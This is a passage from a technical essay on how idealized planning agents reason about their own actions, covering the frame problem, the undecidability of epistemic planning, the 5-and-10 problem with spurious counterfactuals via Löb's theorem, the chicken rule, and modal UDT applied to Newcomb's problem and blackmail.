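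McCarthy and Hayes try to solve this with a term for the person's *idea* of the combination. Anyone can dial their own idea of it, and if the idea is right, the safe opens. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) objects that this treatment is too weak. Suppose the combination is 11L-22R-33L. Dialling that sequence is feasible for anyone who knows how to work a dial, and it opens the safe. By that reasoning, anyone could open the safe, even without knowing the combination.

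Moore's own principle is that an agent can achieve P by an action if it knows that the action would achieve P and knows *what action it is*. Someone who knows how to dial combinations knows what action "dial 11L-22R-33L on this safe" is, but may not know what action "dial the combination of this safe" is, because they may not know the combination. The same principle covers telephoning a person whose number the agent doesn't know and pushing a block to a place it can't locate, which would otherwise need separate rules.

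Logical omniscience helps an agent open some safes. Let N again be the 600-digit product of two secret primes, and suppose a notice on the safe's door states that the combination is the smaller prime factor of N. No human burglar can open the safe, but an omniscient agent that has read the notice can, because the digits follow from the notice and the axioms of arithmetic. If the owner instead chose the combination by rolling dice, omniscience doesn't help.

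The agent can still plan to find out the combination. If it is written on a piece of paper, "read the paper, then dial what is on it" is a plan whose success may follow from what the agent knows. Green has a similar case, in which a robot knows no route from b to c but knows that a guide lives at b. Some discoveries need more inference. In Moore's example, an agent using litmus paper to test a solution has to see the paper's colour, know that someone dipped the paper in the solution, and know how the colour depends on acidity. A person who merely finds red litmus paper on a table learns nothing about any solution. An omniscient agent always draws the conclusion if it has all three pieces of knowledge, but it needs every one of them.

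Many of the facts that a plan depends on are so mundane that a designer forgets them. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person could get into conversation with someone by looking up their number and dialling it. The proof failed because nothing in the premises implied that the person still had a telephone after opening the phone book. This is the frame problem. With n actions and m fluents, the designer may need up to mn axioms about what does *not* change. Logical omniscience doesn't help here either, because if the axioms leave open whether the person still has the telephone, knowing all their consequences won't settle it.

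### When no plan provably works

Adding the dull facts raises another difficulty, because they have exceptions. The page with the number might be missing, the caller might be blind, the phone company might have printed the wrong number, or the system might be out of order. McCarthy and Hayes list seven such possibilities and remark that one can think of as many more as one likes. Some of the axioms are false if these possibilities are left out, but once they are included, it no longer follows that dialling leads to a conversation.

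A planner that acts only on proofs then has nothing to do. Zoe's choice about feeding the hen was of this kind, and she needed probabilities and utilities to make it. McCarthy and Hayes doubted that one could attach probabilities to every sentence, since the numbers are not usually available. They suggested operators for "normally" and "probably" instead, but warned that the idea might prove useless. They were surely right about the numbers. But an agent choosing between two plans that might each fail needs some way to compare the risks, and it can't derive one from its axioms unless the designer put it there.

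### Planning over nested beliefs

Plans can also aim at what people know. Suppose the goal is for Bill and Sue each to know a secret, p, without knowing that the other knows it. Telling Bill and then Sue in private achieves this. In *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* (2013), Aucher and Bolander proved that no program can determine, for every problem of this kind, whether it has a solution.

A task in their framework has a finite set of possible worlds, a finite list of actions, and a goal sentence that can nest statements about knowledge to any depth. A plan is a finite sequence of the actions. An earlier proof by Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen needed three agents and actions that change the physical world, while the 2013 proof uses only actions that change what agents know or believe.

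The proof encodes two-counter machines as planning tasks. A two-counter machine is a simple program that can add one to either of two counters, subtract one, test for zero and jump between instructions. Aucher and Bolander represent the two counters and the number of the current instruction by the lengths of three chains of possible worlds. Each step of the machine becomes an action that changes those lengths, and the goal is to reach the machine's halting instruction. A plan therefore exists exactly when the machine halts, and no program can determine, for every such machine, whether it ever does.

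Whether the problem is decidable depends on the number of agents and the axioms for K. Every logic in the table includes Closure plus the axioms shown for it.

| Logic | Added axioms | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| KT | Truth | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| K4 | Positive introspection | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| S4 | Truth, Positive introspection | Undecidable | Undecidable |
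| K45 | Positive and Negative introspection | Decidable | Undecidable |
| S5 | Truth, Positive and Negative introspection | Decidable | Undecidable |

These results hold if the language has at least two basic facts. With one agent, the two decidable cases are those with both kinds of introspection. In these cases, any sentence about what the agent knows about its own knowledge reduces to one without nesting, so the search has only finitely many states to visit. This argument fails with a second agent, because sentences about what Bill knows about Sue's knowledge do not reduce in that way.

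A program that tries every sequence of actions in order of length will find a plan if one exists, but may search forever if none does. Logical omniscience removes only part of this difficulty. When a plan works, checking it is a finite calculation, so PA proves that it works, and an agent that knows every theorem of PA has the plan. But if PA is sound, there must be some tasks with no plan for which PA can't prove that none exists. Otherwise a program could settle every task by listing the theorems of PA until it found the relevant one, and no program can settle every task.

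A halting oracle would close this gap by telling the agent whether the patient program ever stops. If it does, the agent runs the program and gets the plan; otherwise, the agent can give up and do something else. The oracle would not create a plan where there is none, choose the goal, or correct a mistaken description of what Bill knows at the start. It also works only for ordinary programs, so it cannot settle tasks in which Bill's behaviour depends on consulting the oracle.

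### Deliberating about a settled choice

Philosophers have raised a different doubt about well-informed planners. If an agent already knows what it will do, it seems to have nothing left to decide. Isaac Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In his example, Sam is certain that he will not hand over his wallet, so he does not regard handing it over as possible and cannot weigh it as an option. Levi also argued that a rational agent that assigned probabilities to its own options would have to give each of them 0 or 1, so his argument rules out even uncertain predictions of one's own choice while deliberating.

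Wolfgang Spohn similarly concluded in 1977 that a model of decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's own options. The agent doesn't need them, because it ranks its options by what would result from each and not by how likely it is to take them. Bets also can't reveal these probabilities in the usual way, because an agent that accepts a $100 bet at good odds that it will go to the airport can go there and collect.

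The claim gets its most careful defence from Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, which concludes that a perfectly rational omniscient agent is impossible. "Omniscient" here means knowing every truth, including truths about the future. Baker grants that an agent may predict its action *because* it has decided on it. The trouble comes from certainty that rests on other evidence, such as brain scans and the laws of nature. Suppose the agent will in fact go to the airport:

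1. The agent is certain that it will go, and certain that going depends on its deciding to go.
2. This certainty does not rest on its own decision, so no act of will can revise it.
3. A coherent mind cannot decide against going while it remains certain of both things.
4. So deciding on an alternative is outside the agent's power.
5. An alternative it cannot choose could come about only by luck, and in this case it doesn't. So for this agent, going is inevitable.

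Before Baker gave this derivation, David Hunt had objected that such arguments make the agent reason like a fatalist. The fact that something will happen does not put it outside one's control, and a rational agent has no reason to think it does. Baker answers Hunt with the five steps, and if they work, fatalism is correct for this one unusual agent. Erik Carlson pointed out that a person can predict an action on independent evidence and still believe that deliberation will cause it. Baker accepts this, but does not see why it would be rational to think a question through when one already knows the result.

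Wlodek Rabinowicz discusses a more practical reply, that the agent can set the prediction aside while it deliberates. Baker answers that ignoring what one knows makes sense only if the information is irrelevant or misleading, and that judging this requires a standard for a good decision. The theories Baker criticises have no such standard, since they *define* a good decision as whatever the ideal agent would choose. Baker allows that a less ambitious theory could have one. A planner whose goal comes from outside does have one, so the reply seems to me to hold for the design of planners.

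A logically omniscient agent does not necessarily know the future, because its premises may not determine it. But if those premises include its own source code and every input the code will receive, its action is the result of a calculation, and it knows the result of every calculation that finishes. Baker's problem can therefore arise without brain scans or oracles.

McCarthy and Hayes recognised that a planner needs to distinguish what it can do from what it will do. They model the world as a system of connected machines. To find out what one machine can do, they cut the wires that carry its outputs and consider what someone could achieve by feeding in signals at the cut. In one of their examples, the second machine never enters a certain state, but the first machine can put it there because some sequence of outputs would do so. They consider this the right notion of "can" for a planner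 because the planner "does not know (has not computed) in advance what it will do". This reason holds for an ordinary program, but not for an omniscient agent with access to its own code, which would already know what it will do.

### The planner outside its world

The box example avoided all this. Its axioms describe a box, three places and two pushes, but not QA3, the search for the proof, or how the robot comes to push anything. The planner was not part of the world it reasoned about, and neither is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The term push(b, c, s₁) could therefore stand for a definite situation, with the box at c, whether or not the robot ever made the push.

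McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is "only an approximation" for any action other than the one that will actually occur. People asked how they would feel tonight if they had challenged someone to a duel may reply that they can't imagine the state of mind in which they would do it. Their feelings would depend on whether the words had popped out by themselves or someone had given them a belligerence drug. McCarthy and Hayes call this a blemish on the formalism and hope for a better device.

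Suppose the axioms also include the planner's own program, and the agent compares its options using sentences of the form "if I push the box, then ...". If the program will leave the box alone and the agent can prove this, it can also prove that "I push the box" is false. A material implication with a false antecedent is true, so if the agent reads these sentences as material implications, it can prove all of them, including "if I push the box, it ends up at c" and "if I push the box, the house burns down".

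## Rating actions when the agent can read its own program

An agent that can prove every sentence beginning "if I push the box" needs a rule for picking which one to act on. The simplest rule is to use the first one it finds. Let A stand for the agent's action and U for the resulting utility. For each action a, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities in order and rates a by the first number u for which PA proves "A = a → U = u". It then takes the action with the highest rating. A program that chooses this way is called a proof-based agent.

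Vladimir Slepnev described such an agent in 2011 as a precise model of updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory for situations where the environment may depend on what the agent's program decides. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses how the agent can go wrong. The agent has its own source code and that of its world, as well as a halting oracle, so no search runs forever.

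In a simple example, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and its utility is the number of dollars it gets. It should rate the notes at 5 and 10 and take the $10 note. But suppose its list of utilities for the $5 note starts with 5 and its list for the $10 note starts with 0.

### How the agent proves that it takes $5

PA proves each of these lines. The two starred lines depend on the order of the lists.

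1. A = 5 → U = 5. This follows from the program of the world.
2. □(A = 5 → U = 5). Line 1 has a proof.
3. (∗) The agent rates the $5 note at 5.
4. □(A = 5) → □(A = 5). This is trivially true.
5. □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10). The agent takes only one note, so a proof that it takes the $5 gives a proof that it does not take the $10.
6. □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0). A material implication with a false first half is true, so a proof of "A ≠ 10" gives a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0".
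7. (∗) □(A = 5) → the agent rates the $10 note at 0.
8. □(A = 5) → A = 5. By lines 3 and 7, the ratings would be 5 and 0, and the agent takes the action with the higher one.
9. A = 5. This follows from line 8 by Löb's theorem.

PA is sound, so the agent does take the $5. This is the 5-and-10 problem. The sentence "if I take the $10, I get 0" is a spurious counterfactual, which the agent can prove only because it provably does not take the $10.

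Löb's theorem applies because PA itself proves line 8, the condition that *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses. Line 8 also depends on how the agent's program uses proofs. A reply in the online discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* notes that an agent's action differs from its knowledge of that action. A different program could take the $10 when it finds a proof that it takes the $5, and line 8 would then fail. The chicken rule is a repair that uses this freedom by making an agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take.

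*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simpler case of the argument. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. A proof that it will kill itself would make it do so. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the agent kills itself. Nobody would write that rule on purpose, since proving that you will do something is no reason to do it. Lines 4 to 8 show that the 5-and-10 agent contains a rule of the same kind, even though its program only mentions utilities.

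### Why the argument does not also prove that it takes $10

PA cannot also prove A = 10 unless it is inconsistent, because the agent takes only one note. Although the notes look interchangeable in this argument, they differ in the starred lines. Each of these lines goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof before any rival", and proving that step in PA requires facts about the search order. Here the step can be proved because the agent checks 5 first for the $5 note and 0 first for the $10 note.

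With the same lists, the reverse argument would need this line:

> □(A = 10) → the agent rates the $10 note at 10.

But the agent checks 0 before 10, so PA would have to show that if it proves A = 10, it does not also prove "A = 10 → U = 0". An inconsistent PA would prove both, so ruling this out amounts to proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. The reverse argument for the $10 therefore requires the agent to know that a certain proof does not exist, while the argument for the $5 only requires certain proofs to exist.

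If we change the lists so that the agent checks 0 first for the $5 note and 10 first for the $10 note, the same argument with the notes swapped shows that PA proves that the agent takes the $10. This is the right choice, but the agent still gives the $5 note a spurious rating of 0.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a version in which the asymmetry is easier to see. (An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so that the world can contain its program or predictions of it.) Their agent spends a limited time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

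> (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)

If the agent finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 5, and if it takes the $10, it gets 0". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5 and gets 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and by Löb's theorem P has a proof. There is no matching argument for the $10 because the agent takes it only when its search fails. Eigil Rischel, commenting on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same material, first suspected that the system was inconsistent and then arrived at this explanation.

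### True premises and unlimited computation

The agent makes no logical mistake and believes nothing false. "A = 5 → U = 5" is true. "A = 10 → U = 0" is vacuously true, because the agent does not take the $10. "A = 10 → U = 10" is vacuously true for the same reason, and the agent could also have proved it directly from the world's program. The two sentences about the $10 do not contradict each other, since together they imply only that the agent does not take it. A better description of the world wouldn't help the agent, because it already has a perfect one.

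The agent isn't short of computing power either. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle that no real computer could match. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has a time limit, but more time makes it do worse. It takes the $10 by default if it stops before finding any proof, but always takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

Experience would not correct the error either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never observes what the $10 is worth. Its behaviour also keeps the spurious sentence true.

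### Proofs of limited length

In 2021 Alex Flint retold the problem with a self-driving car. The car can take a fast route that arrives at 1pm or a slow one that arrives at 2pm. It considers three arrival times, 1pm, 2pm and 3pm, which gives nine sentences of the form "if I take FAST, I arrive at this time, and if I take SLOW, I arrive at that time". It puts the nine in random order and looks for a proof of each in turn, up to a million characters long. When it finds a proof, it takes whichever route has the earlier arrival time in that sentence. By chance, this sentence comes first:

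> If I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take SLOW, I arrive at 2pm.

If the car proves this, it takes the slow route and arrives at 2pm. The second half is then true, and the first half is vacuously true. So proving the sentence would make it true, and Löb's theorem appears to show that the car will find a proof.

A commenter objected that Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, while this car stops at a million characters. That is true of the original theorem. The commenter also found a mistake in Flint's first version, where the car looked for a proof that each sentence was *consistent* with its model of the world. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't produce such a proof. Flint changed the step so that the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself.

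A theorem from Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, deals with the length limit. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system proves this:

> For every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k. The theorem has several conditions:

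- The system can represent every computable function, as PA can.
- It can write the number k in about lg k symbols, where lg k is roughly the number of binary digits in k.
- It allows abbreviations in proofs.
- Checking a proof inside the system must not be too costly. Let E(n) be a bound on the number of characters the system needs to prove "φ has a proof of n characters" when there is one. Then k must eventually outgrow every multiple of E(c × lg k), for any constant c. The limit on proof length can also be some other computable function f(k) in place of k, if f(k) outgrows the same quantity.

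The theorem works because one general proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. Raising the limit from a million characters to a billion lengthens the binary numeral only from 20 digits to 30, so the proof fits within any large enough limit.

Critch thought it reasonable to expect E(n) to grow in proportion to n in practical theorem provers. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a concrete system based on PA, without abbreviations, and proved that a proof of "φ has a proof of n characters" needs at most polynomial length in n. This bound is weaker than Critch's estimate but still enough, because any power of lg k grows more slowly than k. They also checked the results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

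Let p(k) be the sentence about the two routes for a car with a limit of k characters. The car checks this sentence first, so the system can prove that a short enough proof of it would make it true. By the bounded theorem, every car with a large enough limit takes the slow route.

The objection is partly right, because a small enough limit does protect the agent. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but not where it lies, so we don't know which side of it a million characters falls on. But a small limit also stops the agent from proving useful things. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will defect, meaning refuse to cooperate. The opponent's entire program is an instruction to defect. The search fails with a limit of 10 characters but succeeds with a limit of a billion, which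 is about 200,000 pages.

### Whether "if" is the mistake

Other readers of the car example thought the problem lay in how "if" was interpreted. One argued that the programmers had used material implication to express "if X, then Y happens", although the two have different meanings, and asked why this mattered more than any other programming error.

That diagnosis is correct. The designer wanted a counterfactual, a statement of what *would* happen if the agent took an action, including one it will not take. But the diagnosis doesn't tell the designer what to use instead, and the obvious candidates fail too:

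- **Conditional probability:** The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10 is P(A = 10 and U = 10) / P(A = 10). If the agent is certain that it takes the $5, this is 0/0, which is undefined.
- **Other possible worlds:** We could ask what happens in a possible world where the agent takes the $10. But if the program is fixed, and so is its input, its output is a matter of logic. There is no possible world in which the same program returns a different answer. Demski and Garrabrant call the statements an agent would need here "counterlogicals", and note that this requirement rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

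Another objection was that the car may conclude "if I take FAST, I arrive at 3pm" only by assuming that it takes SLOW. This is true of the intermediate steps. Line 6 of Benson-Tilsen's derivation likewise depends on the assumption that A = 5 has a proof, but Löb's theorem removes that assumption at line 9.

People manage this kind of reasoning without trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might say that they would have to be blind to take the $5. This prediction about the $5 is absurd but harmless, because they take the $10 anyway. A formal agent can instead make the absurd prediction about the $10 and take the $5. How people avoid this is not well understood, so programmers cannot yet follow the instruction to "use the ordinary meaning of *if*".

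### Whether anyone would build such a planner

An ordinary route planner estimates a time for each route from distance and traffic, then picks the fastest. It does not reason about what its own program will do, so it has no 5-and-10 problem. Readers who found Flint's car too strange to build were therefore partly right. The derivation is not evidence that existing navigation software, or any other planner without a model of itself, will fail in this way.

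In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Abram Demski recalls that someone seriously proposed something like this agent, and warns that a programmer unfamiliar with spurious proofs could write one by accident. The design sounds sensible, since the agent considers each action, proves what it leads to, and chooses the best.

Having the agent look for short proofs first works in the basic 5-and-10 world, where the honest proofs are very short, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this safeguard can fail. Suppose the world runs a long, complicated computation before paying out the 10. The honest proof that the action that pays 10 is better gets longer, because it now has to cover that computation. The spurious proof stays about the same length, because it only has to show that the agent never takes that action. An agent that checks short proofs first may then find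 the spurious one. If the computation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right action, so a test in that world would not reveal the fault.

Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that the idea of "the consequences of an action" is unclear when the agent is part of the world, even if it knows everything else and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They do not predict that intelligent machines will get stuck because they infer their own actions, and the problem interests them whether or not anyone builds this planner.

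### The cost of removing the agent's self-knowledge

The natural remedy is to keep the agent's own program out of its reasoning. Benson-Tilsen describes how the designer can ask what follows if some program π takes the $10, rather than what follows if *this* agent takes it, where π ranges over all the programs that could stand in the agent's place. Some of those programs do take the $10, so the first half of the conditional is no longer provably false, and the ratings come out as 5 and 10. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* contains a similar proposal, to reason about specially constructed "counterfactual agents" instead of the agent itself.

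This is a complete solution if the world responds only to the action the agent takes, but it discards knowledge that the agent may need in other worlds. For example, a car whose program makes it slow at right turns should prefer routes with few of them, and it has to examine its own program to discover this by itself. Benson-Tilsen keeps the self-reference because an agent should be able to recognise copies of itself by logical deduction.

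Scott Garrabrant gives an example in the comments on *Decision Theory*. An agent and its twin run exactly the same code, and each chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. If they take different notes, both get 0. Since they always make the same choice, they can only get $5 each or $10 each, so they should take the $10. But suppose we evaluate taking the $10 by replacing the agent's program with a different one and leaving the twin unchanged. If the twin takes the $5, the notes don't match and the result is 0. This method treats the twin's choice as a fixed part of the environment, although the same computation determines both choices.

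Garrabrant used the twin to answer a commenter's proposal that the agent disregard any proof about its own action, because there is always a tiny chance it will do something else. Such an agent can still prove things about its twin, and those proofs can have the same effect as proofs about itself. If it reasons that the twin makes the same choice it does, it rates the $10 at 10. If it also has a proof that the twin takes the $5, it rates the $10 at 0 as well. Suppose the agent takes the $5 when its ratings conflict. Then a proof that both take the $5 would produce the conflict in both programs, and both would take the $5. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

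The commenter replied that tiny random chances in both programs would block the proof about the twin as well. Garrabrant had already objected to relying on private randomness like this. If the designer guarantees that the random bits affect nothing else in the world, they have supplied the separation between agent and environment that the agent was supposed to work out.

A predictor raises the same difficulty as a twin. If someone predicts the agent's action by reading its program, and acts on that prediction, the prediction depends on the program. An agent that treats the prediction as unrelated to its choice will misjudge its options. Removing the agent from its model of the world therefore means deciding what else to remove with it. An exact copy seems an easy case, but Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to treat a similar agent or an approximate simulation.

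Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do does not solve the problem either. A real agent may know its source code perfectly and still be uncertain about its hardware, so it need not assign probability 0 to any action. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. An agent with damaged circuits would probably do other harmful things too, so the agent expects going right to end badly and keeps going left. The conditional probability is now well defined, but it describes what happens when the agent malfunctions, not what would happen if it chose to go right.

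A logically omniscient agent that knows its program and its input cannot avoid the problem. An agent with limited reasoning can still face it, because it may find a short spurious proof.

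## Repairing the proof search

The 5-and-10 agent goes wrong because it can prove that it will not take the $10 note. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov worked out a way to prevent this: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." An agent that follows this advice takes any action it has proved it will not take, so a sound system can never prove that the agent will not take a given action.

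*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) builds this idea, the chicken rule, into a proof-based agent. Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, which is harder than choosing between two notes because the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two closed boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000, and box 2 contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only box 2. Beforehand, a perfect predictor put the $1,000,000 in box 2 only if it predicted that the agent would take just that box. An agent that takes only box 2 therefore gets $1,000,000, and an agent that takes both gets $1,000.

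A well-known argument favours taking both boxes. The predictor has already set the contents of the boxes, so the choice can't change them. If box 2 is full with probability p, taking only box 2 is worth 1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is more for every p. The argument holds under causal decision theory, which rates an action only by what it causes.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call causal decision theory the modern academic standard but think it fails on problems of this type. The theory holds the prediction fixed while varying the action, so it considers an impossible case in which the predictor expects one box and the agent takes two. Many decision theorists are not persuaded by this objection and think a program playing against an exact copy of itself should likewise treat the copy's move as fixed.

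The dispute matters less to a designer, who chooses the program before the predictor reads it. The designer's choice affects what goes into box 2, so even causal decision theory recommends writing a program that takes only box 2. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know their system well enough to predict it with 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, programs that take only box 2 average $900,000 and programs that take both average $101,000.

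### Slepnev's agent

In Slepnev's version the world is a program U that runs the agent's program A twice, once to decide whether to fill box 2 and once to pay out. Write A = 1 for taking only box 2 and A = 2 for taking both. The agent again has both source codes and a halting oracle, and it follows three steps:

1. For each action a, ask whether PA proves A ≠ a. If it does, take a at once.
2. For each action a, find a utility u for which PA proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
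3. Take the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. Slepnev calls it "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

Two lemmas show that the agent takes only box 2.

**Lemma 1.** PA proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both follow from the world's program alone. If A returns 1, it does so both times, so the world fills box 2 and pays out its contents. If A returns 2, box 2 stays empty and the agent gets the $1,000.

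**Lemma 2.** PA proves no other utility for either action. Suppose it also proved A = 1 → U = 42. U cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove A ≠ 1. By step 1 the agent would then take action 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible if PA is sound. (If PA also proved A ≠ 2, the agent would take whichever action it checked first, and one of those two statements would still be false.)

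The agent therefore rates its actions at 1,000,000 and 1,000 and takes only box 2. Slepnev originally wrote in Lemma 2 that PA would become inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only be unsound. PA would have proved something false, but it need not also have proved the negation.

The same two lemmas work for the $5 and $10 notes. The derivation that led the agent to the $5 fails at the step "if PA proves A = 5, then A = 5". If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, it also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and step 1 then makes the agent take the $10.

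One reader asked why not use a program that always returns 1, which also wins the million. Slepnev replied that his agent works for many different worlds. It gets the best result whenever PA proves what each action leads to, and it doesn't need to be told where its copies are. If someone replaces U with a scrambled program that PA can prove equivalent, the agent finds the same utilities. Its main limitation is step 2, where it gives up if an action has no provable utility. Slepnev says this often happens in games between players with different programs or payoffs.

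The proof takes place outside the agent. Lemma 2 relies on the soundness of PA, which PA cannot prove, so the agent doesn't know that its ratings are the only ones with proofs. It also doesn't know what it will do, because if PA proved A = 1, PA would also prove A ≠ 2, and the agent would take both boxes. We can predict the agent because we reason in a stronger system, such as standard set theory, which proves that PA is sound.

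### Whether a better search order would do

The chicken rule is drastic. Choosing a good search order might be a milder fix, because the original 5-and-10 agent takes the wrong note only with certain search orders. Benson-Tilsen proved what choosing the search order can achieve for agents that lack step 1 and know their own search order. These agents have finitely many actions and break ties in favour of the higher-numbered action. Their utility depends only on the action taken, and PA can prove the utility of the chosen action.

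Such an agent rates each action either at its true outcome or at the first outcome on that action's list. If it rated an action at any other number, PA would prove two different outcomes for the action, so it would prove that the agent does not take it. PA would then prove every outcome for the action, and the agent would have stopped at the first one on the list. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true outcomes and the first outcome on each action's list.

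With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first outcome it checks for the better action is lower than both of these:

- the true outcome of the worse action
- the first outcome it checks for the worse action

The reason is again Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proved that the agent does not take the better action. The agent would then rate that action at the first outcome on its list and the worse action at one of the two numbers above. Both numbers are higher than that first outcome, so the agent would not take the better action. PA can prove this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take the better action.

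In the world with two notes, where ties go to the $10, the theorem gives these results:

| First outcome checked for the $5 | First outcome checked for the $10 | Note the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The agent that checks 0 first for both notes chooses correctly only by luck. PA proves that the agent does not take the $5, so the agent rates the $5 at 0, which is spurious but harmless. If the agent broke ties in favour of the $5 instead, the same search order would make it take the $5.

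With more than two actions, one can apply the rule to each pair, and the agent takes the action that wins every comparison. Suppose there is also a $20 note, and the agent's lists start at 5 for the $5 note, 10 for the $10 note and 0 for the $20 note. The $20 note loses to both of the others because its list starts too low. The $10 note beats the $5 note, so the agent takes $10 when it could have had $20.

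A designer who knew the true outcomes could choose the lists to suit them, but would not need the agent. Benson-Tilsen therefore asks which search order works whatever the outcomes are, and shows that the agent must begin every list with the highest possible outcome, or with a symbol ∞ that counts as higher than any outcome. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would rate that action at ∞ and take an action with that rating. But if PA is sound, the agent never misrates the action it actually takes, and no action is really worth ∞, so PA has no such proof.

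Benson-Tilsen sums this up in a section title, "Playing chicken is the only way to win". The proof assumes that outcomes can be arbitrarily high, and there are small exceptions when they cannot. If the only possible outcomes are 0, 5 and 10, and ties go to the $10 note, the agent can safely start with a rating of 5 for that note and 10 for the other. A spurious rating could then make it pass over the $10 note only if the other note really paid 10, the highest possible outcome. This exception is too narrow to help a designer. The corollary covers only agents that rate actions by searching for proofs in this way, so it leaves room for a different kind of repair.

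### Trying the best outcome first

A later design makes the best-first order the whole of the decision procedure. Its usual name is modal updateless decision theory (MUDT), and it works like this:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome in turn, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves that an action gives this outcome, take that action and stop.
3. If no search succeeds, take a default action.

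"Modal" refers to provability logic, the logic of the symbol □, which can express the agent and its world as short formulas. The term "modal agents" comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which used such formulas to study programs that read one another's code.

Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* starts with the question "Would you like some chocolate?" The agent says yes if PA proves that saying yes gets it chocolate, and otherwise says no. If a stands for "the agent says yes" and u for "the agent gets chocolate", the agent's program is the formula a ↔ □(a → u).

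Suppose that saying yes gets the chocolate, so u ↔ a. PA trivially proves a → a, so the agent says yes. Now suppose that saying *no* gets the chocolate, so u ↔ ¬a. The sentence a → ¬a amounts to ¬a, and the agent's program becomes:

> a ↔ □¬a

The agent says yes exactly when PA proves that it says no. This is the chicken rule, although nobody wrote it into the program. If PA proved ¬a, the agent would say yes and PA would be unsound. Since PA is sound, it has no such proof, so the agent says no and gets its chocolate.

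Newcomb's problem works the same way. The best conceivable result is $1,001,000, from taking both boxes when both are full.

- **$1,001,000 by taking only box 2.** PA proves that this action does not pay $1,001,000. If it also proved that it does, it would prove that the agent does not take only box 2. But the agent would respond to that proof by taking only box 2, so a sound PA has no such proof.
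- **$1,001,000 by taking both boxes.** The same argument applies.
- **$1,000,000 by taking only box 2.** PA proves this from the program of the world, so the agent takes only box 2.

In general, if PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent then takes either that action, which would make PA unsound, or another action that provably gives the best outcome. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, Slepnev's username, 2017) claims that spurious sentences have no proofs at all, which is slightly too strong. In a comment on the post, Benja Fallenstein gives the precise result, which is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs.

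Fallenstein's counterexample is the choice between the two notes. Suppose the only outcomes are 10 and 5, and the agent checks the $10 note first. PA proves that this note pays 10, and therefore that the agent takes it. PA then also proves "if the agent takes the $5, it gets 10". This statement is spurious, but the agent is already taking the best option. An agent with an explicit chicken rule could never prove which note it takes. Even MUDT can prove this only if it happens to check the $10 note first. If it checks the $5 note first, a proof that it takes the $10 would make it take the $5, so there is no such proof.

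Soares and Fallenstein apply the method to blackmail. A researcher with a copy of a trading program's code can release a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a program that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher expects this and releases the virus. A proof-based agent can choose between the policies "pay if blackmailed" and "refuse if blackmailed". PA proves that refusing leads to the best outcome, losing nothing, because the researcher predicts the refusal and never releases the virus. The agent therefore refuses.

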